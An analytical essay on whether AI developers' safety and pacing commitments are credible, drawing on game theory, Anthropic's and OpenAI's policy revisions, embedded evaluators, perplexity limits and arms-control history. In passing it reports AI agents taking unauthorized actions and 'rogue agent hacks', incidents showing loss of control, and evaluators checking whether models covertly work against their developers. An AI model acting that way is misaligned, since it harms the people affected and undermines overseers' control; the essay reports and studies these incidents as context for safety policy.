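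Conditions that every developer must meet are hard to satisfy. Suppose five developers each promise to pace development if all five can show that they have adequate safeguards, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Probability for each developer | Both of two | All of five | At least four of five | All of ten |
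|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 74% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 98% | 60% |

Letting one of the five fall short raises the chance from 33% to 74%, but the other four must then accept that one developer may race. The five developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent. A frightening incident or a new law could persuade all five at once, and if they always made the same choice, the chance would be 80%.

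The argument for conditional promises is that they remove the fear of being exploited. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pace before it paces too. If it can wait for proof, it gets 4 when the rival paces and 2 when the rival races, an average of 2 + 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival paces. Racing regardless gives it 2 + *p*. The conditional promise is at least as good for any value of *p*, so even a developer that deeply distrusts its rival loses nothing by making it. This works only if the developer can see what its rival is doing in time to match it, and one of them still has to provide proof first.

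The same protection also reduces what a pretender risks by making the promise. In the earlier costly-signal example, an ordinary pretender lost 18 from a six-week delay and gained 10 from the trust it won. If rivals grant that trust as soon as the developer makes the promise, and the promise has a 33% chance of taking effect, the expected loss is only about 6, so even a pretender that meant to keep its word would make the promise. With a 74% chance, the expected loss is about 13, and that pretender would refuse. So the more likely a condition is to come true, the more a rival can learn from a developer's willingness to accept it.

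A developer that makes a conditional commitment insincerely can also demand proof that no rival could supply. A sincere developer wants its condition to be met, so it has reason to name the evidence it would accept and to offer its own. OpenAI took a step in this direction in its statement of 30 November. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI wants every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. This gives rivals a test to meet, although OpenAI did not promise to stop at a threshold if others refuse to.

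### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the effect of penalising developers that break a shared promise. In the model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Taking safety precautions has a cost in every round. A developer that skips them avoids this cost and moves *s* times as fast, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that destroys all its gains.

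The prize largely determines which outcome is best because it is far larger than anything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk of disaster. They therefore do better than two safe developers if (1 − *r*)*s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 1.5, this requires a risk below about 33%. But unsafe development spreads at risks up to about 78%, because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, both developers tend to end up unsafe even though they would be better off if both were safe.

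Han and colleagues then let developers agree to be safe before the race starts. This commitment is conditional because it takes effect only if both developers accept it. Each developer can follow one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Safe if the other also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Conditional cooperator that punishes | Yes | The same, but punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
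| Pretender | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Unconditionally safe | No | Always safe |
| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe |

The punishment slows down the developer that broke its commitment. Either its partner imposes the punishment, which also slows the partner somewhat, or an outside institution does. A developer that never committed faces no punishment. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

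Han and colleagues found that sanctioned commitments led to the socially better outcome at every level of risk in a short race. At intermediate risk, they produced considerably more safe conduct than punishment without prior agreements. At low risk, where everyone gains from faster development, they left developers free to decline and move fast, whereas punishing all unsafe conduct would have held back useful innovation. Sanctions reduce what a developer gains by pretending to commit. Without them, a pretender benefits from its partner's restraint and wins the race, whereas conditional cooperators know not to hold back when a developer is openly unsafe.

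The model probably makes voluntary commitments look better than they would be for the most dangerous AI systems. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If disasters also hurt everyone else, unsafe development would benefit society only when the risk was much lower, and letting companies opt out would be harder to defend. The model also includes a sanction that AI companies lack, since none of them can slow a competitor's research for breaking a promise. A government could do so if it had the power to block training, which Amodei wants the United States to have.

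### Escape clauses

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and other parts of the framework.

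Under the clause, the actions of the least careful company can loosen the rules for a more careful one. If each of four rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, OpenAI could consider using the clause in about 34% of years. A rival that wants to rely on OpenAI's safeguards therefore has to predict how the whole industry will behave.

Yet an escape clause can also make a promise more believable. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied trade agreements that let governments temporarily restore protection for an industry in trouble. Governments cannot foresee when domestic pressure will make open trade politically unbearable, so without an escape clause they would refuse to sign or would abandon the agreement at the first serious crisis. Rosendorff and Milner show that escape clauses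 make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that a government incurs a penalty each time it uses one.

Suppose keeping a safety rule reduces an AI developer's payoff by 2 in an ordinary year and by 12 in a year when a reckless competitor is about to overtake it. If using the escape clause reduces its payoff by 5, the developer keeps the rule in ordinary years and uses the clause in an emergency. If the reduction is 1, the developer uses the clause every year and the rule has no effect. If the reduction is 15, the clause is useless, and the developer will be tempted to break the rule in an emergency. A rival can believe the promise when the reduction is 5, because the developer can use a clause that everyone knew about and so never has a reason to break the promise.

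To use its clause, OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace Anthropic's clause to a footnote in the 2023 policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

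A developer that wants to escape a commitment will choose the easiest way out, though, and rewriting the policy may be easier than using the clause. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A notice period of several months would make rewriting harder and give rivals time to respond.

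### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy without invoking the escape clause. In earlier versions, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, omits this pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

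The company kept its existing safeguards but mainly gave up the promise of stronger ones for more capable models, such as security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing model weights. That level of security is now only an industry recommendation. In exchange, the company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding.

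Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

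The first promise will seldom apply, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires unanimity, so a single careless competitor can defeat it. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but it would not necessarily delay a model to do this.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was also conditional, because it had an escape clause, but it started from the opposite default. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful competitors are. Suppose that 20% of the time the evidence shows they are careful, 20% of the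 time it shows they are careless, and 60% of the time it is unclear. The old default would keep strict safeguards in place 80% of the time, and the new one only 20%.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every developer. It said that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

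Anthropic gave further reasons from two and a half years of using the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that newer models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest of its security levels was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

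Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said the old policy had also distorted Anthropic's judgement. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have forced a slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a developer's safety reports less trustworthy, and rivals lose information they could have used to judge the developer.

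Critics objected more to Anthropic breaking its promise than to the new policy. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for breaking its word. Ruby Bloom complained that this was the second time Anthropic had gone back on an assurance. In 2022 Anthropic employees had reassured him that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and after it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still carried some weight.

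Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They feared other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning of danger in a way that a published report of unacceptable risk would not. But they had already considered a pause unlikely, and preferred an honest admission to a promise Anthropic would not keep. Observers who had never believed the pledge lost little trust when Anthropic withdrew it.

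The timing of the change supports both sides. Anthropic announced it openly and before any threshold had forced a pause. An insincere company could have kept the pledge for publicity and quietly dropped it just before a release. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and turned the requirement into an industry recommendation.

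Two earlier revisions also came shortly before a promise would have become demanding. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it first released a model with third-level protections, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level did not require such protection. A sincere developer may well discover a rule's flaws only when it tries to apply the rule, so sincere revisions will also cluster around deadlines. But sincere revisions should sometimes make the rules stricter, and these three mostly removed obligations. A later update, in April 2026, did tighten the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and veto the reviewers.

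### The price of backing down

A public promise constrains a developer only if someone punishes the developer for backing down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish presidents for backing down. He asked Americans to judge a president who let one country invade another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had first threatened to stop the invasion. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Since he let the invasion happen in both versions, the empty threat explains the difference.

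Anthropic broke a promise to hold back, much like a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy, Michael McKoy, Paul Poast and Geoffrey Wallace, used a survey experiment to compare such presidents with those who abandoned a threat. People punished both, but they punished going in less, partly because they reacted differently when the president cited new information, which apparently excused going in more readily than backing out. A developer that promised restraint and says it has since learned more can therefore expect a fairly mild reaction. Anthropic gave this kind of explanation, citing ambiguous tests and changed politics.

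Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that such punishment matters much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they argue that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. AI companies also tend to leave themselves room to change their commitments, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Its investors do not seem to have held the revision against it for long, since they bought its shares in the offering nine months later. If breaking a pledge does a company this little harm, a developer that doesn't intend to keep the next pledge could make it at little risk.

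Rivals may still remember a developer's past commitments, though political scientists disagree about whether they should. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how governments judged their opponents in several crises, including the Berlin disputes of 1958 to 1961. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for Western forces to leave the city and let the deadlines pass, yet American and British leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's current power and interests, not by whether the opponent kept its word before.

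In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found the opposite. Their data on many international disputes showed that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also explain why studies of single crises could miss this. By the time a crisis starts, past behaviour has already shaped what leaders believe about an opponent's interests, so leaders need not mention it. Countries with a reputation for firmness may also avoid many crises altogether, and studies of crises leave out the ones that never happened.

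If Press is right, a competitor deciding how to respond to Anthropic's six-week postponement should largely ignore the abandoned pledge and ask whether Anthropic is able to hold back now and has reason to. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, the abandoned pledge should lower the competitor's expectations of Anthropic. Both studies concern threats of force, and a rival knows far less about a company's interests than governments knew about Soviet missiles and Berlin. That is a reason to give more weight to the company's record.

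That record now includes restraint that no pledge required. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had slowed parts of its development and testing after the summer's incidents to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it runs its models. In April, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. Neither these pauses nor the later six-week delay clearly meets that test. But Anthropic had already given up its pledge, so fear of breaking it cannot explain either. Both are therefore better evidence of what the company wanted at the time than a pause under the old policy would have been. A rival can learn less from them about whether Anthropic will pause again, because it remains free not to.

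*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as GPT-6 Astra neared the critical level for hacking ability, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Like Anthropic's revision, this one came when a threshold was about to apply, and a rival can judge it the same way, by comparing what the old and new versions require of a model at that level.

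## What a rival can check

A rival can compare two versions of a published safety policy, but it usually cannot see whether the developer follows either. A rival learns nothing from a sacrifice that nobody can see, however much it hurts the developer, because a developer that only pretends to care about safety can claim to have made the same sacrifice.

In an earlier example, 80 in 100 sincere developers and 40 in 100 pretenders would postpone a training run, so a rival that saw a postponement raised its estimate of the probability that the developer was sincere from 50% to 67%. If the rival sees only the announcement, the other 60 pretenders can announce a delay and still train on schedule. If they all do, 80 sincere developers and 100 pretenders announce delays, and an announcement lowers the rival's estimate from 50% to about 44%.

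### When cheating pays

A developer that cares only about its own gain will keep a promise if

*pL* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches it cheating, *L* is what it loses if caught, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, *p* must be more than one in three. The table gives the minimum *p* for other values.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught is 30 | Loss if caught is 60 |
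|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 40 | No chance is high enough | 67% |

The formula assumes that a developer who cheats keeps the gain after being caught. If a regulator could make the developer delete the model, a one-in-four chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating when the gain is 10 and the loss is 30.

Weak checks can also deter cheating when combined. Three independent checks that each have a 15% chance of catching a cheat have a 39% chance together, which is enough to deter cheating in the first example, while two have only a 28% chance. But a developer that expects to win a decisive lead worth 100 will cheat even if it is sure to be caught, unless the loss from being caught is greater than 100. Rivals facing such a developer need to detect the cheating early enough to stop it or catch up.

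### The postponed run and the prospectus

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original November date, and Tech Trenches points out that they will not see the day pretraining starts either. They would need to know both dates to catch a false delay.

The best public evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that Anthropic put the delay at more than a month in the filing and cited the need to protect the model's weights from theft, one of the two main reasons in Amodei's later essay. Anthropic disclosed the delay before November began, so it can't have missed its starting date for some other reason and then called the slip a safety measure.

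Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care, and a deliberate lie can be a crime. Investors had good reason to care about a delay, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

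But the law protects investors, not rivals. If Anthropic had secretly trained its model on time, the company would probably have been worth more than the prospectus implied, and investors would have had little loss to sue over. Regulators could still act, but liability deters a company more from exaggerating its prospects than from exaggerating its restraint. Liability also does little to raise the chance of detection. Doubling the loss from 30 to 60 lowers the required chance of detection to 17%, which is still unattainable if nobody outside the company can see its computers. It would be even harder to expose a false reason for a real delay, such as a company citing a security upgrade when it was actually short of chips.

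The prospectus is more persuasive because Anthropic had a motive to leave the delay out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, interprets the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to make it sound like a normal business. A company presenting itself that way would be unlikely to invent a delay that made it look slower than its competitors.

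Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal data can supply some of the missing dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, listed three unreleased models whose training runs had finished in July, August to September, and September to October. METR's review ended on 29 October, too early to cover the delay, but an evaluator with similar access could confirm that no new pretraining run started before January.

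### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic pledged to admit outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called such evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check, among other things, whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which would seem to include both the postponed run and the 14-day wait.

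In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

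OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo has published detailed terms, which the table compares with METR's terms at Anthropic.

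| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside excluded subjects | OpenAI approves contacts and joins the loop before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
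| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

In September, Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. A rival can count this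 as a partial commitment and compare the next agreements with the first.

Evaluators may also fail to notice cheating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

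Even when evaluators find a broken promise, they may be unable to publish the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of METR's most useful evidence from the November report on how fast the company was improving its models. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. If an evaluator has a 60% chance of noticing a broken promise and a 50% chance of being able to publish what it found, rivals learn of the breach only 30% of the time, which is not quite often enough to deter cheating in the first example. Rivals would learn of breaches more often if the evaluator were allowed to report them without publishing the evidence, provided rivals trust the evaluator.

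METR has earned some of that trust by contradicting Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. The companies still choose their evaluators, so a rival may reasonably wonder whether they would invite a harsher one back.

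### Perplexity as a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure of progress that developers could publish themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reported how well successive models predict text they did not see in training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity on a text of *N* tokens is

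−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%. The recent model began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

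This measure suits Anthropic's postponement unusually well because it tracks pretraining. If Anthropic published dated scores, a rival could look for the gap that a delayed run should leave. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare, since developers train on different data and test on different texts. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce its scores. An evaluator could test every developer's base model on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens, but a model trained on more text of that kind would still have an advantage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief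 also doubts that scores from different laboratories are directly comparable.

The score also leaves out progress after pretraining. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. A rival that watched only this number would have thought OpenAI had made little progress. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and put its effort into later training stages.

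Pachocki adds that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that floor, small improvements may bring larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks cautious might allow a dangerous gain. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Such a limit could not deter a pretender without a chance of detection and a penalty.

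Pachocki admits that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A company that was only pretending to be committed to safety would rather keep its position secret, unless the scores also impressed investors.

### Incident reports and computing power

Incident reports can show why a developer stopped work, but they usually come out afterwards and in the developer's own words. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Rivals learned of both pauses from the companies themselves. They could compare the explanation with what victims of an incident reported, but they could not see the halted training.

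Counting incident reports can also mislead a rival. A developer that has 10 incidents and notices 80% of them will report 8, while one that has 20 and notices 20% will report 4, so the more dangerous developer will look safer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court confirms that number, rivals can compare it with what OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. That comparison would be better evidence of OpenAI's honesty than the number alone.

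Computing power leaves more physical evidence. Satellite images and building permits show roughly how large a data centre is and how much electricity it can draw, but not whether its chips are pretraining a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's delay could therefore be genuine and still leave its total use of computing power unchanged.

Cloud companies know more about what happens in their own data centres. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, which is also one of its shareholders and competitors. Google may be able to tell when a very large job starts, but confidentiality terms would normally restrict how it uses that information. It also can't see what Anthropic runs on Amazon's machines.

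Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on, and a developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also need to know where all the chips were. The system could show when a pretraining run took place, but developers would have to install it before rivals could rely on it.

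### What openness costs

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and militaries will cut corners on safety if they fear that others are doing so, and that they could be more cautious if each could show that it posed no significant danger to others. Showing this is hard because the same AI system has harmless and harmful uses, and because the evidence may expose private data, trade secrets or security measures. Brundage wants much more research on problems like these.

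Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. If so, full openness about Anthropic's progress would undermine the purpose of pacing. However, a developer that was only pretending to pace itself would give the same explanation, so rivals need someone who has seen the redacted material to say whether it is true. METR is allowed to comment publicly on redactions at Anthropic as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

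Evidence about security raises a similar problem. A rival would learn a lot about the six-week delay from a list of the weaknesses Anthropic was fixing, but the list would also help anyone planning to steal its models. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but may help the other side win a conflict if it reveals much more. Sometimes no level of monitoring can expose cheating without creating that risk, and governments then prefer to keep arming.

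Brundage suggests several ways to get more assurance from less disclosure. Neutral auditors could vouch for particular claims without publishing the evidence. Companies could exchange information in small steps as trust grows, or governments could require all of them to disclose the same things, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage. He also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. A developer hiding a training run from an evaluator would then also risk being reported by any engineer working on it.

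He recommends prominent trials of such methods, modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. AI has no equivalent yet, though the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI could test some of these methods on a small scale.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987

Three years before that experiment, the Soviet Union had tried to show restraint by not testing at all. Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium began on 6 August 1985 and, after several extensions, lasted almost 19 months. It was fairly easy to check, because seismometers in other countries can detect all but the smallest underground explosions.

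The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing as propaganda. Officials said the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and could afford to stop for a while, an objection that was fair in the first months but weaker after a year. They also said the United States could not verify a complete ban. In July 1986 American seismologists began installing instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The administration answered that private monitoring could not replace official verification, and that the country needed to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons.

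That second reason would have applied even with perfect monitoring. Records of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 show the same disagreement. The Americans wanted to start by improving verification of existing test limits, and to reduce testing only as arsenals shrank, while the Soviets wanted to negotiate a complete ban. Washington preferred testing to a mutual halt, so proof that the Soviet Union had stopped gave it no reason to stop too. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. Gorbachev took them as evidence that Washington wanted military superiority, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

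The seismologists had more influence in the House of Representatives and within the Soviet government. In August 1986, the House voted to suspend most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring, although the measure did not become law. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists' project also helped Gorbachev defend the moratorium against military leaders who wanted to resume testing. An AI developer that opens itself to inspection may likewise persuade legislators and its own staff before it persuades a competitor. If a competitor keeps asking for more proof, the developer can ask what evidence would change the competitor's plans.

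### The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Soviet leaders could not confirm that the American weapons program had stopped. A secret weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both countries joined, did not provide for routine inspections.

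The renunciation was also a weak signal because the United States gave up little. American officials reviewing the programme before Nixon's decision doubted that the weapons had much military value for a country with nuclear arms. A government that only pretended to disarm could have made the same announcement and kept a small secret programme at little risk.

Many Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly continued its biological weapons programme after renouncing it, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The American government may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of such a programme. The effect of those reports on Soviet decisions remains uncertain.

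The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme in the 1970s, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It did so partly because it suspected the United States, but also because Soviet scientists had promised their leaders new weapons from genetic engineering and a treaty without inspections made cheating look safe. American intelligence agencies suspected cheating, especially after anthrax from a military facility killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

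Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had expected to find a hidden programme and came away convinced that none existed. By his account, military members of the delegation still wanted to report that they had found one.

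## How prior beliefs shape what a rival sees

Rivals often draw different conclusions from the same act because each fits it to what it already believes. Some of the officers who toured American weapons sites with Ken Alibek in 1991 still wanted to report a hidden programme, though they had seen the same things he had. A rival that expects bad faith can attribute almost any concession to weakness, trickery or necessity. It is sometimes right, but in other cases no concession could have changed its mind.

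### When disbelief is reasonable

A rival that strongly doubts a developer's sincerity should still be doubtful after a fairly good signal. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is sincere, and the developer then postpones a training run, which sincere developers do twice as often as pretenders. The rival's estimate should rise only to about 18%. It would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 to reach the 2/3 probability at which it would pace in the assurance game.

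A rival can also reasonably discount a concession if the developer may have had no choice. Suppose that 80% of sincere developers and 20% of pretenders would postpone a training run if they were free to choose, but that any developer short of chips would have to postpone it. If a rival initially thinks the developer is 50% likely to be sincere and knows there is no shortage, a postponement raises its estimate to 80%. The estimate rises to only 60% if the rival thinks a shortage is 50% likely, and to 52% if it thinks one is 90% likely.

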